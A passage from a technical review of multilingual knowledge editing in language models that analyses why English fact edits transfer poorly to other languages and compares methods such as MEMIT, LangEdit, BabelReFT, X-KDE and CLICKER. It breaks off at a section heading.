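The gap is almost the same in German and Hindi, although the model retrieves over eight times as much of the edit in German. A tester who looked only at the gap would miss this difference.

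### How little of the edit the other key retrieves

German retrieved about 40% of an English edit at its best layer, around layer 12. Hindi and Urdu stayed below 8% at every layer, and Chinese was in between. The order was the same in Gemma-3-4B, though most values were lower.

Verma and colleagues attribute the weak retrieval to differences between the languages' covariance matrices. But the formula for α contains only the English matrix and the two keys, so a difference between matrices can't directly lower α. More likely, the weak retrieval and the matrix differences both arise because the model represents the languages differently.

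As evidence, they compare the directions that each language's keys use least, and report angles above 75° between English and the distant languages (90° is perpendicular). These directions are hard to estimate from limited text because many of them are used about equally little. Two separate samples of English might also give large angles, and comparing them would provide a baseline.

Editing in batches causes another problem, because an Italian question about Feynman also retrieves parts of the residuals for other facts. With MEMIT, these unwanted contributions were 8 to 20 times as large as the intended ones in Hindi and Urdu, compared with 4 to 5 times in German. In a batch of 50 facts, each intended contribution comes with 49 unwanted ones, and the measure adds up their squares, so the ratio would be √49 = 7 if all were equally large. The typical unwanted contribution was therefore smaller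 than the intended one in German, but larger in Hindi and Urdu.

### Training the model to align its languages

If mismatched keys were the main problem, bringing them closer should help edits transfer. Verma and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning layers 16 to 25 before making any edits, using up to 2,000 zsRE facts in parallel translations. They trained the hidden state at the last token of each subject's name to be more similar to the state for the same fact in another language than to the states for other facts in the batch. They also trained the model on next-token prediction with Wikipedia text to try to preserve its general abilities.

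The keys moved closer together, even for CounterFact facts not used in training. In German, α rose from 0.212 to 0.858, but γ rose only to 0.486 and the perpendicular part fell only to 0.861. The relative gap is then √((0.486 − 0.858)² + 0.861²), or 0.94, almost the same as before. In Hindi, α rose to 0.618, but γ was 0.261 and the perpendicular part grew to 0.952, so the gap increased to 1.02.

In both Hindi and Urdu, α is now more than twice γ. The English edit now reaches these languages, but most of the change it adds is wrong. On these averages, it leaves the layer's output further from the native target than it would be with no edit.

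The effect on the model's answers is harder to judge. The next table gives the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one, and the average change in the model's preference for the new answer, before and after the alignment training:

| Test language | Relative gap | New answer more probable (%) | Change in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | | 50.78 → 63.59 | 0.24 → 1.45 |
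| German | 0.95 → 0.94 | 72.62 → 61.17 | 0.38 → 1.18 |
| Hindi | 0.92 → 1.02 | 49.61 → 50.19 | −0.02 → 0.00 |
| Urdu | 0.90 → 0.99 | 46.70 → 59.22 | −0.03 → 0.06 |
| Chinese | 0.99 → 1.00 | 33.59 → 39.51 | −0.20 → −0.15 |

The paper reports, based on the percentages, that alignment helped in Urdu and Chinese and hurt in German, but the changes in preference suggest otherwise. The average effect of a German edit tripled. In Urdu, the average effect after training was 0.06, which multiplies the ratio between the two answers by only 1.06. A change that small is unlikely to explain a gain of 12.5 percentage points. The alignment training probably also changed which answers the model preferred before any edit, and scores for the unedited aligned model would show whether it did.

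The English edits also became much more effective, so the German improvement may not come from better transfer. AlphaEdit allows a cleaner comparison because its English edits already worked well before training. Its effect in German rose only from 4.63 to 4.78, and fell slightly in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. In Gemma-3-4B, alignment lowered ROME's success rate in 14 of 15 combinations of language and layer.

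Alignment also lowered accuracy on XNLI, a test in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy fell by 4 to 8 percentage points in every language. Urdu accuracy fell from 45% to 37%, losing about two-thirds of its margin over guessing, which gives about 33% with three possible answers. Longer training did more damage. In Gemma-3-4B, perplexity on Urdu text, a measure of how badly a model predicts it, rose from about 15 to nearly 300 by the fifth pass through the data.

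### Choosing another layer

The perpendicular part might be large only because layer 20 was the wrong place to edit. To check this, Verma and colleagues measured it at seven layers for each of 82 facts and picked the best layer separately for each fact and language:

| Test language | Perpendicular part at layer 20 | At the best layer for each fact |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.864 | 0.774 |
| Hindi | 0.895 | 0.801 |
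| Urdu | 0.872 | 0.775 |
| Chinese | 0.933 | 0.795 |

Layer choice evidently explains only a small part of the mismatch. The measured improvement also overestimates what someone making only an English edit could achieve, because choosing the layer requires the native residual, which they don't have. Picking the lowest of seven noisy measurements would lower the average even if all the layers were equally good. For Hindi, the best layer ranged from 4 to 24, and no layer was best for more than 27 of the 82 facts.

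Longer answers didn't reduce the mismatch either. Among 382 zsRE facts with answers of 1 to 16 tokens, the perpendicular part changed little with length, except in Chinese, where it rose from 0.892 for one-token answers to 0.972 for answers of five or more tokens.

### Predicting the missing part

If the Italian residual were related to the English one in a regular way, a program could learn the relation from facts edited in both languages, then predict the Italian residual for a new fact and use it to correct the English edit. Verma and colleagues tried this for four languages with three predictors: a linear model, a small neural network, and a method that averages the residuals of the most similar known facts. They trained each predictor on 60% of the facts and tested it on the rest.

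They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average residual. At layer 20, the best results were 0.036 for German, 0.028 for Chinese, 0.012 for Hindi and 0.008 for Urdu. The highest value at any layer was 0.084, for German at layer 28, so the predictors left at least 91% of the variation unexplained.

These low values seem to conflict with the German γ of 0.470. Based on the averages, the part of the German residual along r₁ accounts for about 21% of the residual's squared length, far more than 3.6%. One explanation is that R² does not measure what the residuals of all facts have in common. If so, most of the resemblance between English and German residuals has little to do with the particular fact. But the predictors also used residuals compressed from 4,096 dimensions to at most 100, which may have removed useful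 information.

The paper also derives a lower bound on the error of any such correction. Let f be a function that turns the English residual into a corrected one. Then, averaged over facts:

> E‖r₂ − αf(r₁)‖² ≥ η · Var(r₂)

Here Var(r₂) is the variation of the native residuals around their average, and η is the share of it that the best possible predictor can't explain from r₁ and α. The bound covers every correction that uses only the English residual, however complicated. It doesn't cover methods that also use the keys, the wording of the question or the name of the test language.

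The bound is a theorem, but the value of η is an estimate. For German it is 0.964 (1 minus 0.036), and an untested predictor might do better than the three in the experiment. The published estimates also leave out α, so they fit the bound only if α contains no further information about r₂, a condition Verma and colleagues state explicitly. The bound limits how close the layer's output can come to the native target, but it does not directly show whether the model gives the right answer.

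### Whether a large gap means a wrong answer

Later layers don't respond equally to every part of the edited layer's output. Suppose that in the two-dimensional example the probability of the right Italian answer depends only on the second coordinate. A native edit raises that coordinate by 2, and the English edit raises it by 1.5. The English edit then has three-quarters of the desired effect, although its relative gap is 0.56. Most of that gap is in the first coordinate, which doesn't affect the probability.

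Verma and colleagues make the same point in general form. They define a transfer penalty as the additional increase in the log-probability of the right answer that a native edit achieves compared with an English one. For small changes:

> penalty ≈ u · g

The vector u is the direction in which the log-probability of the right answer rises fastest. The penalty is small when the gap is small, but also when a large gap is nearly perpendicular to u. This approximation is less accurate for large changes, which edits can make.

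The gap was only weakly related to the penalty. Across layers 12 to 24, the rank correlation was 0.22 for German, 0.20 for Urdu, 0.12 for Hindi and 0.11 for Chinese. The linear correlations were between 0.10 and 0.18, so the gap linearly explains only 1% to 3% of the variation in the penalty. With so many measurements, these correlations are statistically reliable but too weak to predict which edits will fail.

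The results by layer even suggest the opposite. The relative gap was smallest around layers 16 to 20, but the penalties for the distant languages were largest there. Native edits may work best at these layers, which would leave more room for an English edit to fall short.

Research on steering vectors gives another reason for caution. A steering vector is added to a model's hidden states to change a trait of its output, such as politeness. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many different vectors can have the same effect, because some directions don't affect later layers. They derived vectors for five traits in two ways and tested them on two models. The cosine similarity between the two vectors for a trait ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects on the output differed by at most about a quarter of a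 standard deviation.

Similar effects could also mean that neither vector did much, especially when the vectors point in partly opposite directions. Steering also differs from editing because it adds the same vector for every prompt, while an edit mainly changes the output for one subject. But the basic argument applies to both, so a different direction alone doesn't prove that an edit will have a different effect.

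### Chinese and English edits as whole matrices

Hu and colleagues used MEMIT to make the same edits to Llama3-8B in Chinese and in English, then compared how each set changed the weight matrix of layer 12. They chose this layer because the model's representations of the two languages differed more there than in the other three edited layers. Treated as vectors, the two changes had a cosine similarity of only 0.027 to 0.042, for batches of 1 to 1,000 facts. They conclude that edits in the two languages lie in separate subspaces.

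Random vectors in high dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular. Two with 4,096 entries typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.016, and for matrices with 59 million entries the typical value is ±0.00013. A similarity of 0.027 between matrices of that size is very small, but over 200 times what is typical for random ones. MEMIT favours certain directions in all its edits, however, so edits of unrelated facts would be a better comparison than random matrices.

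A low similarity between matrices also can't show which of the two problems occurred. The change for a single fact is a column times a row, where the column is the residual r and the row a comes from the key. For two such matrices, the cosine similarity is a product:

> cos(ΔW₁, ΔW₂) = cos(r₁, r₂) × cos(a₁, a₂)

Verma and colleagues' averages imply a similarity of about 0.29 between English and Chinese residuals. If the similarity between the rows were 0.1, the similarity between the matrices would be 0.03, which is within the range that Hu and colleagues found. So the residuals can be far from perpendicular even when the matrices are nearly perpendicular.

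Two of the other measurements add little evidence for separate subspaces. The relative difference between the two changes was above 1.40, but any two perpendicular vectors of equal length have a relative difference of √2, or about 1.41. The angle between the subspaces was nearly 80° for small batches, but the calculation used ten directions from each matrix. The change for a single fact has only one direction, so the other nine are arbitrary.

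The overlap between neurons suggests some sharing between languages. Hu and colleagues selected the neurons that changed most in each language, then divided the number in both sets by the number in at least one. The result stayed below 0.32, and they describe the sets as largely disjoint. But two sets of equal size with a value of 0.32 share about 48% of their members, which fits the overlap of around 50% in the paper's appendix. If each set contained 5% of all neurons, random sets would share only about 5% of their members. Some neurons may change a lot in every edit, though, so the overlap also needs to be compared with that between edits of unrelated facts.

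When the researchers made each edit in both languages at once, the combined change was almost exactly the sum of the separate Chinese and English changes (cosine similarity above 0.976). This explains why the combined edits scored about the same in each language as the separate ones.

But when two groups of edits have keys that barely interact, MEMIT's formula gives nearly the sum of their separate updates, so the updates for two batches of unrelated English facts should add up too. The result suggests that the model has dissimilar keys for the two languages, but it is not evidence about their residuals.

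### The missing control within one language

To judge how much of the mismatch comes from a change of language, we need to know how different two edits of the same fact are when both are in English. The closest available test is the comparison of 21 reversible facts by Verma and colleagues, which also covered Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. The last column gives the cosine similarity with the original English residual, calculated from the averages:

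| Other version of the prompt | γ | Perpendicular part | Implied cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 0.556 | 0.718 | 0.61 |
| English, reversed | 0.522 | 0.829 | 0.53 |
| German | 0.591 | 0.826 | 0.58 |
| Chinese | 0.400 | 1.031 | 0.36 |
| Hindi | 0.229 | 0.941 | 0.24 |
| Urdu | 0.190 | 0.920 | 0.20 |

German resembles the English variants, but for Hindi, Urdu and Chinese the perpendicular part was on average 0.246 larger than for an English paraphrase (95% confidence interval 0.177 to 0.322). Rewording therefore doesn't explain all of the mismatch in these three languages, but squaring the averages suggests that it accounts for roughly half of the squared perpendicular part in Chinese and about 60% in Hindi and Urdu.

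Part of the additional mismatch may come from the script, since the residual has to make different tokens more likely. One could measure this effect by making the native Hindi edit with the answer in Latin letters and comparing its residual with the usual one.

Neither Verma and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues report two edits made from the same English prompt with different random openings, so nobody knows how much of the mismatch comes from the search for the value alone. Any such variation would also make the residuals harder to predict. For the Feynman edit, four comparisons with the English residual would separate the possible causes:

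| Residual compared with the English one | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Same prompt, new random openings | Variation from the search |
| "Who was Richard Feynman married to?" | The search and the wording |
| "Chi è la moglie di Richard Feynman?" | The search, the wording and the language |
| An Italian question about another person's wife | Similarity that doesn't depend on the fact |

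A tester can also check which problem caused a wrong answer by changing the edited layer's output while the unedited model processes the Italian question. The tester first adds the whole English residual r₁ at the last token of Feynman's name. If the model now answers "Gweneth Howarth", the English change works in Italian and the key was the problem. If the answer is still wrong, the tester adds the native residual r₂ instead. If r₂ works, the English edit made the wrong change for Italian. If neither works, the native edit has a problem too, perhaps because this layer or token is a poor place to edit the fact in Italian.

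## Making edits carry over to other languages

Methods for editing facts in several languages differ mainly in what they require. An editor with access to the model's weights and a translation of the fact can write it in every language. Another method needs only a list of the subject's names. Someone who uses a model through a company's interface can only change the prompt.

### Writing the fact in every language

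The most direct way to address weak transfer is to translate the Feynman edit and make it again in each language. This worked for Chinese and English in Hu and colleagues' tests on Llama3-8B. But it requires a correct question and answer in every language, and it multiplies the number of edits, so 1,000 facts in 12 languages become 12,000 edits to the same few matrices.

Sun, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints*, tested what happens as such edits accumulate. They applied 2,400 MzsRE edits to one model in batches of 100, with 400 edits in each of six languages (English, German, Dutch, Spanish, French and Chinese). Their method, LangEdit, extends AlphaEdit by recalculating the directions it may write in before each batch, rather than only once, and by including the keys of all earlier edits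 in the calculation. A later edit in another language should then leave the layer's output for the key of an earlier English edit unchanged.

With this protection, the Italian edit can use only the part of its key that is perpendicular to the English key. The more similar two languages' keys are, the smaller this part is, and the larger the weight change has to be to add the same residual.

The table shows accuracy on the edit prompts and the average F1 on four tasks from XTREME, a multilingual benchmark that has nothing to do with the edits:

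| Method | Llama3-8B, edits | Llama3-8B, XTREME | Qwen2.5-7B, edits | Qwen2.5-7B, XTREME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 31.2 | 69.3 | 33.5 | 71.9 |
| MEMIT | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3 | 60.6 | 93.5 | 73.0 |
| LangEdit | 82.5 | 66.2 | 93.9 | 74.1 |

Both models collapsed when edited with MEMIT. On Qwen, MEMIT had scored 75.8% after 1,600 edits in two languages, so the collapse came with more edits and more languages. AlphaEdit prevents most of this damage by protecting existing facts. LangEdit improves the edits themselves only slightly over AlphaEdit, and its clearest benefit is a 5.7-point higher score on XTREME with Llama3.

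Sun and colleagues measured interference between languages by comparing AlphaEdit models edited in all six languages with models edited in only one. The multilingual models scored up to 3.3 points lower on the edits and 3.2 to 15.2 points lower on XTREME, but they apparently also received six times as many edits. Testing a model with 2,400 English edits would separate the effect of mixing languages from the effect of the number of edits.

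Some edits also carried over to languages that had not been edited. Sun and colleagues used LangEdit to make edits in related languages, then tested a language they had left out. Accuracy in that language was 24 to 28 points above the unedited baseline, about half of the 51 points that Llama3 gained when it was edited in all six languages. They credit LangEdit's design, but they report no such test for AlphaEdit, which might do just as well between related languages.

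Another variant edited only the English facts with AlphaEdit and used Google Translate for the other languages. It reached 63.0% on the edits, well below LangEdit, but scored 75.5 on XTREME, higher than the unedited model. Someone who cares more about the model's general abilities than about every fact might prefer it.

LangEdit took about 26 minutes per batch on Llama3 using one A100 GPU, so all 2,400 edits would take around ten hours, compared with eight and a half for AlphaEdit. The order of the languages made little difference.

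A single edit can damage a model's performance in languages other than the one it was made in. Green and colleagues searched for the most destructive single edits made by fine-tuning one layer (FT-M). One Japanese edit ruined question answering in several languages. A German edit harmed English much less than it did the other languages, so someone who checked only English could easily miss the damage.

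### Merging one update per language

An editor can calculate a separate weight change for each language and merge them, instead of editing one language after another. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* with 700 MzsRE facts in 12 languages, or 8,400 edits in one batch. Each score below is the average of four accuracies (edit prompts, paraphrases, unrelated questions and portability) across all the languages. The last row shows models edited and tested in one language at a time.

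| Merging rule | Llama3.1-8B, MEMIT | Llama3.1-8B, AlphaEdit | Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 46.2 | 46.4 | 47.8 | 49.5 |
| Sum, shared covariance | 59.6 | 58.0 | 61.0 | 53.7 |
| Mean, shared covariance | 39.2 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.0 |
| TSVM | 55.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | 58.2 |
| One language only | 63.9 | 62.2 | 67.1 | 68.5 |

"Shared covariance" means that the calculation for each language uses the keys of the edits in all 12 languages. TSVM, a technique from research on merging fine-tuned models, keeps only the strongest directions of each language's update and makes them perpendicular to those of the other languages.

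A simplified case can explain why the first four rules differ so much. Suppose that every language needs the same residual r for Feynman, and ignore the terms that protect old knowledge. The 12 keys are either identical or all perpendicular to one another. After merging, the layer adds the following amounts for any one of the keys:

| Merging rule | Identical keys | Perpendicular keys |
|---|---|---|
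| Sum | 12r | r |
| Mean | r | r/12 |
| Sum, shared covariance | r | r |
| Mean, shared covariance | r/12 | r/12 |

Only the sum with shared covariance adds the right amount whether the keys are perpendicular or overlap. A plain sum works for perpendicular keys, which fits the finding by Hu and colleagues that Chinese and English edits are nearly additive. But nine of the 12 languages here use the Latin alphabet and spell many names alike, so their keys probably overlap, and a plain sum then adds the same change several times. Sun and colleagues summed separately calculated updates for their six languages, and the XTREME score fell to 14.5.

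The mean with shared covariance makes only a twelfth of the intended change in either case. Its scores are almost the same for MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which suggests that it barely edited the models. Lee and colleagues don't report scores for the unedited models, but these scores are probably close. With them as the baseline, the best multilingual rule achieves about 83% of the single-language gain with MEMIT on Llama3.1 (20.4 of 24.6 points) and about 61% with AlphaEdit on Qwen (16.1 of 26.5 points). As in the LangEdit study, the multilingual models held many more edits than the single-language ones, so the shortfall isn't due purely to language.

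Lee and colleagues also multiplied the finished update by a constant before adding it to the weights. The best constant was usually slightly above 1, so slightly enlarging the update can improve accuracy somewhat without changing the editing method.

Two older methods look for parts of the network that the languages already share. LU-LAFNs identifies neurons that help recall a fact in any language and makes the edit through them. MEMLA trains small added weights (LoRA) and uses a mask to restrict them to selected neurons. Lee and colleagues note that the LU-LAFNs experiments edited one fact at a time in 12 languages, so they don't show how well the method works on thousands of facts. Sharing neurons also mainly helps with the key. The languages may still need different residuals, as Verma and colleagues found.

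### Attaching the edit to the subject's names

BabelReFT, the method Green and colleagues built alongside their test set, requires only the subject's names in each language, not the fact itself. Before the model processes a text, a program searches the text for any listed name of an edited entity, in any of the 60 languages. "Richard Feynman", "Dick Feynman" and the Japanese spelling all activate the same small module, which changes the hidden states of the tokens in the name but leaves the model's own weights unchanged.

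For a hidden state h with d numbers, the module for one entity computes:

> h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b − W₂h)

W₁ and W₂ are m × d matrices, where m is very small, and b is a vector of m numbers. Roughly, W₂h gives the hidden state's current values along m directions, W₁h + b gives the target values, and the module adds the difference back to the hidden state. Training uses only the edit language and adjusts W₁, W₂ and b until the new answer is likely to follow the edit prompt.

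Green and colleagues made all 1,042 test edits to Llama 3.1 8B in English, one after another, and tested the edited model in 11 languages. Reliability here is the rise in the probability of the new answer as a percentage of the largest possible rise, so an unedited model scores zero. The XQuAD score is an average over four languages on a question-answering test in which the model must write the answer. r-ROME is a version of ROME designed to avoid this kind of collapse.

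| Method | English | Italian | French | Japanese | Burmese | All 11 languages | XQuAD exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | | | | | | | 29.6 |
| r-ROME | | | | | | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FT-L | | | | | | 1.5 | 19.4 |
| FT-M | 63.8 | 33.8 | 25.9 | 8.4 | 0.3 | 19.5 | 0.4 |
| GRACE | 99.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 29.7 |
| BabelReFT | 98.5 | 64.4 | 49.9 | 19.4 | 2.2 | 36.5 | 29.2 |

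The average includes English, since GRACE's English score of 99.1 divided by the 11 languages already gives 9.0. Without English, BabelReFT averages about 30, FT-M about 15 and GRACE 0.3. BabelReFT therefore transfers about twice as much as FT-M without ruining the model, whereas r-ROME had fallen to zero on XQuAD after 100 edits.

The long list of foreign names adds only modestly to this transfer. When Green and colleagues restricted the search to names in the edit language, the average over 11 languages fell from 36.5 to 32.1. If the English score stayed the same, the average for the other ten fell from about 30 to 25. English names apparently match many of their targets in languages with the same alphabet. The full list mattered much more for questions that used another name for the subject, where it raised the score from 12.0 to 27.9.

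This approach works poorly in Burmese, where it scores 2.2. A mismatched key can't be the main obstacle, because the module should switch on whenever the question contains a listed Burmese name. The low score may arise because the module learned to make an English answer likely, and a Burmese answer consists of different tokens. Llama may also handle Burmese too poorly for any edit to work. Making edits in Burmese and testing them there would help distinguish these explanations. Chinese had a similar problem in a second experiment with 742 MzsRE edits, where BabelReFT scored 44.3 in German and 5.2 in Chinese.

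XQuAD is an easy test for BabelReFT because most of its questions don't mention an edited entity and so leave the modules switched off. Harm is more likely in questions such as "Where was Richard Feynman born?", which switch on the module that holds the edit about his wife. The choice of benchmark also affects how serious the damage from other methods looks. Belebele is a multiple-choice reading test, so a model can still pick a letter when it can no longer write an answer. After 500 FT-M edits, Belebele accuracy had fallen only from 73.6% to 68.1%, while the XQuAD score had dropped to 1.6.

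BabelReFT needs little storage. With m = 4 and the hidden size of a 70-billion-parameter Llama, 10,000 entities take about 1.3 gigabytes. Its main drawback is that it relies on a list of names. An unlisted nickname or a misspelling won't activate the module, and the search can't distinguish the musician Prince from other princes if the spelling is the same. BabelReFT also doesn't solve multi-step questions, on which it scored 1.3 and FT-M scored 0.1. For example, it can name Feynman's new wife in Italian but can rarely make the further step from her to "designer".

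### Training a model to accept edits

*Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents X-KDE, a method that trains the model once to follow edits given as text, including edits in a different language from the question. After that, a new fact needs no further training. The editor puts the fact in English before a Chinese question, and the model should answer in Chinese.

Each example in the first of the two training stages pairs an edit in one language with a question in the other. If a question doesn't concern the edit, the model learns to keep its old answer. In the second stage, the model learns to prefer a correct answer in the question's language over flawed answers, such as one in the edit's language or a mere transliteration. This stage uses ORPO, a training method that raises the odds of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one.

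Wu and colleagues report these F1 scores for Llama2-chat-7B on Bi-ZsRE, with one edit at a time:

| Edit language | Test language | Reliability | Paraphrases | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 99.9 | 99.9 | 90.2 | 76.4 |
| English | Chinese | 94.8 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 77.4 |
| Chinese | English | 93.5 | 92.2 | 90.6 | 65.6 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 100.0 | 99.1 | 92.9 | 74.1 |

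After English edits, ROME, MEMIT and FT-L all scored between 50 and 52 on the Chinese edit prompts, which suggests that the unedited model would also score about 50. Even with a baseline that high, X-KDE, which scored 94.8, would have made about nine-tenths of the possible gain.

In an ablation without the examples that cross languages, the Chinese score after English edits was only 76.9. Without the examples that stay in one language, the Chinese score held at 94.6 but the English score dropped from 99.9 to 78.9. The model apparently needs practice with each combination of languages, rather than learning a general skill of accepting edits that works in any combination. The second stage contributes much less than the first, raising the average score by 3.0 points for English edits and 1.5 for Chinese ones.

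Portability is clearly lower than reliability, especially for Chinese edits tested in English. Its baseline also seems high, since FT-L fine-tuning scored 55.2 on those questions, compared with 65.6 for X-KDE. If FT-L is close to the unedited model, X-KDE gained only about ten points on questions that require using the new fact, versus around 50 on questions that just ask for it.

Some of the improvement may not reflect better editing. Training raised Llama2-chat-7B's score on a Chinese commonsense test from 4.7 to 45.1, so it also taught the model to answer Chinese questions. In English, scores fell by almost five points on two commonsense tests and rose by ten on general questions. Some of the training examples also come from the same family of datasets as the test, although Wu and colleagues sampled subsets at random to limit overlap.

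### Putting the fact in the prompt

When a model's weights can't be accessed, edits have to be made through the prompt. The basic method is in-context editing with worked examples, known as IKE. *BMIKE-53* (Nie, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested it in 53 languages. Larger models did significantly better, and so did prompts whose examples matched the kind of question, for instance paraphrased examples for a paraphrased question. Even though the prompt stated the new fact, models did worse in languages with non-Latin scripts, partly because they confused the languages in the prompt.

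IKE leaves open which fact to include, so ReMaKE keeps the edits in a store and searches it for each question. CLICKER, by Jiang and colleagues, works in a similar way but adds nothing to the prompt when the search finds nothing relevant. It has three steps:

1. A text encoder turns the question and all stored facts into vectors and finds the closest fact. If the similarity is below a threshold, the model receives the bare question.
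2. If a fact passes the threshold, CLICKER adds it to the prompt with 16 examples in both languages. Some repeat the wording of the fact and others rephrase it.
3. A final instruction makes the model give its answer in the language of the question.

Jiang and colleagues tested the three methods on Multi-CounterFact with 200 edits per language. These are the percentages of exact matches after English edits, averaged over German, French, Japanese and Chinese:

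| Model and method | Reliability | Paraphrases | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, IKE | 33.75 | 38.25 | 22.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ReMaKE | 82.00 | 74.25 | 12.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CLICKER | 84.50 | 78.81 | 99.79 |
| GPT-4o-mini, IKE | 21.50 | 21.88 | 34.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ReMaKE | 84.63 | 73.13 | 21.79 |
| GPT-4o-mini, CLICKER | 94.50 | 92.06 | 99.33 |

On Qwen, CLICKER and ReMaKE are about equally reliable, though ReMaKE is ahead in German (89.0% to 86.0%). They differ much more in locality, where ReMaKE changed seven out of eight answers that should have stayed the same. CLICKER is also faster, taking 0.8 seconds per question compared with ReMaKE's 2.1, because it sends unrelated questions to the model without examples.

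### Why retrieval decides locality

A method that leaves the weights alone can't change an answer unless it changes the prompt. If the search correctly finds nothing, the model receives the same question as before and gives the same answer, apart from any randomness in generation. Locality then depends on how often the search wrongly finds something:

> locality = (1 − f) + f·s

Here f is the share of unrelated questions for which the method adds material to the prompt, and s is the share of those questions whose answers stay the same after the addition. Jiang and colleagues measured something close to s when they made CLICKER add examples to every prompt. For English edits tested in Chinese on Qwen, locality dropped from 98.00% to 0.10%. So s is almost zero, and locality is approximately 1 − f.

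Their other ablations fit this account. The results are for the same setting:

| Version of CLICKER | Reliability | Paraphrases | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 93.00 | 84.75 | 98.00 |
| With ReMaKE's search | 91.50 | 84.70 | 15.25 |
| With ReMaKE's examples | 84.50 | 78.00 | 98.00 |
| Examples added every time | 93.00 | 84.75 | 0.10 |
| Without the language step | 91.50 | 82.25 | 98.00 |

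By the formula, CLICKER's search lets through about 2% of the unrelated questions, and ReMaKE's about 85%. The choice of examples affects reliability but not locality. A good search alone doesn't ensure high locality. When Jiang and colleagues gave IKE the same search as CLICKER, its locality was still only 22.84%, because IKE adds its examples to every question.

The extremely low value of s may reflect a change in how the model phrases its answers rather than a loss of knowledge. The examples consist of short answers, so the model may reply "Zulu" where it used to write a sentence, which fails an exact match. Jiang and colleagues report consistent results with token F1, but a shorter answer lowers that score too. A judge that compares meanings would better estimate the harm.

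CLICKER's search also had an advantage in this test because Jiang and colleagues trained its encoder on the training part of Multi-CounterFact. They used unrelated questions of the same kind as in the test part and taught the encoder to prefer "no relevant edit" for them. On MzsRE, CLICKER kept 97.4% of unrelated answers after English edits to GPT-4o-mini, so the benefit isn't confined to one dataset. But the store held fewer than 1,000 facts, all in one language, and the search became slightly less accurate as the store grew. The tests cover only five languages, all with plenty of training data.

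GRACE has the same difficulty inside the network, because someone has to choose the radius within which an input counts as matching a stored key. In the test with 1,042 edits, the radii shrank as edits accumulated, and questions in another language almost never matched a key. When Green and colleagues tested single edits, tuning for transfer favoured a large radius. The edits then transferred well, but nearly every input matched a key, and the perplexity of Llama 3.1 on ordinary text rose by about 55,000. BabelReFT searches for names instead, so it doesn't need a radius.

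A search that has learned to reject loosely related questions may also reject a question that needs the edited fact but asks for something else, such as the occupation in "What did Richard Feynman's wife do for a living?" Multi-CounterFact has no multi-step questions like this one, so CLICKER's scores don't measure how often this happens. Khandelwal and colleagues designed CLEVER-CKE for multi-step questions, and it checks each retrieved fact before the model uses it.

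### Does the model know the new fact?

After a prompt-based edit, GPT-4o-mini may answer in Italian that Feynman's wife is Gweneth Howarth. Whether the model now knows this depends partly on how we define knowledge, but the answer affects what an editing method can guarantee.

On one view, retrieving a fact from a store and adding it to the prompt does not edit the model, because the weights stay the same and the old answer returns when the fact is missing from the prompt. Jiang and colleagues describe such updates as temporary and call them dynamic, in contrast to static methods, which alter the model's behaviour for every input. The same view applies to X-KDE, even though Wu and colleagues describe the model as internalizing edits. X-KDE's training changed the weights to teach the model how to use edits, but each new fact must still be supplied with the question.

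The opposing view judges knowledge by a model's answers. The usual definition of a successful edit mentions only outputs, and Jiang and colleagues define the edited model as the original model together with the added context. If this combination correctly answers the original question, its rewordings and its translations, and leaves other answers unchanged, it meets the definition. Storing facts in the weights doesn't guarantee that a model can reason with them either. After ROME edits, GPT-J could state every fact in most MQuAKE chains but still failed nearly all the questions that required combining them.

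The second view is reasonable for a whole service, where the store and the search are always present, but it is misleading for the model alone. Someone who copies the model without the store gets the answer "Mary Louise Bell" again. Anyone making a claim about an edit should therefore specify whether it applies to the whole service or only to the model.

### Choosing a method

The results in this table come from different models, test sets and scoring rules, so they show what each method can do but can't be used to rank the methods.

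| What the editor has | Reasonable choice | Result in other languages | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the prompt | CLICKER | 84.5% to 94.5% exact match in four languages | A search for every question, and an encoder trained to reject unrelated ones |
| The prompt, and the means to train the model once | X-KDE | F1 of about 94 between English and Chinese | Parallel training data, and lower scores on some English tests |
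| Access to hidden states, and the subject's names | BabelReFT | 64 in Italian, 19 in Japanese and 2 in Burmese, out of 100 | A list of names, and almost no success on multi-step questions |
| The weights, and the fact in every language | LangEdit, or MEMIT with shared covariance | 82.5% on Llama3-8B with LangEdit, averaged over six edited languages | Correct translations, hours of computing, and interference as edits accumulate |
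| The weights, and the fact in one language only | Translate the fact first, or use one of the methods above | Little transfer to distant languages from ordinary weight edits | Translation errors become part of the edit |

An editor with full access can also combine methods, for example by keeping recent corrections in a store and writing them into the weights in larger batches. None of these studies tested such a combination.

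## What failed transfer says about where models store facts

When an English edit changes the name of Feynman's wife in English but not in Hindi, it is tempting to conclude that the model keeps one record of his marriage for English and another for Hindi. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. If a model stored a fact once, in a form that all languages use, changing the stored fact would change the answer in every language.
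2. An edit changes the stored fact.
3. Edits often fail to change the answer in other languages.
4. So the model stores the fact separately for each language.

Researchers call a single store of this kind an interlingua, a representation that belongs to no particular language. Papers rarely state the assumption that an edit changes the stored fact, but the argument depends on it.

The conclusion is also too strong, because the premises at most rule out a store that every language shares. English and German could still share one while Hindi has its own. English edits transferred to German far better than to Hindi, so anyone who accepts the argument should also accept that English and German probably share some storage.

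### How strongly researchers draw the conclusion

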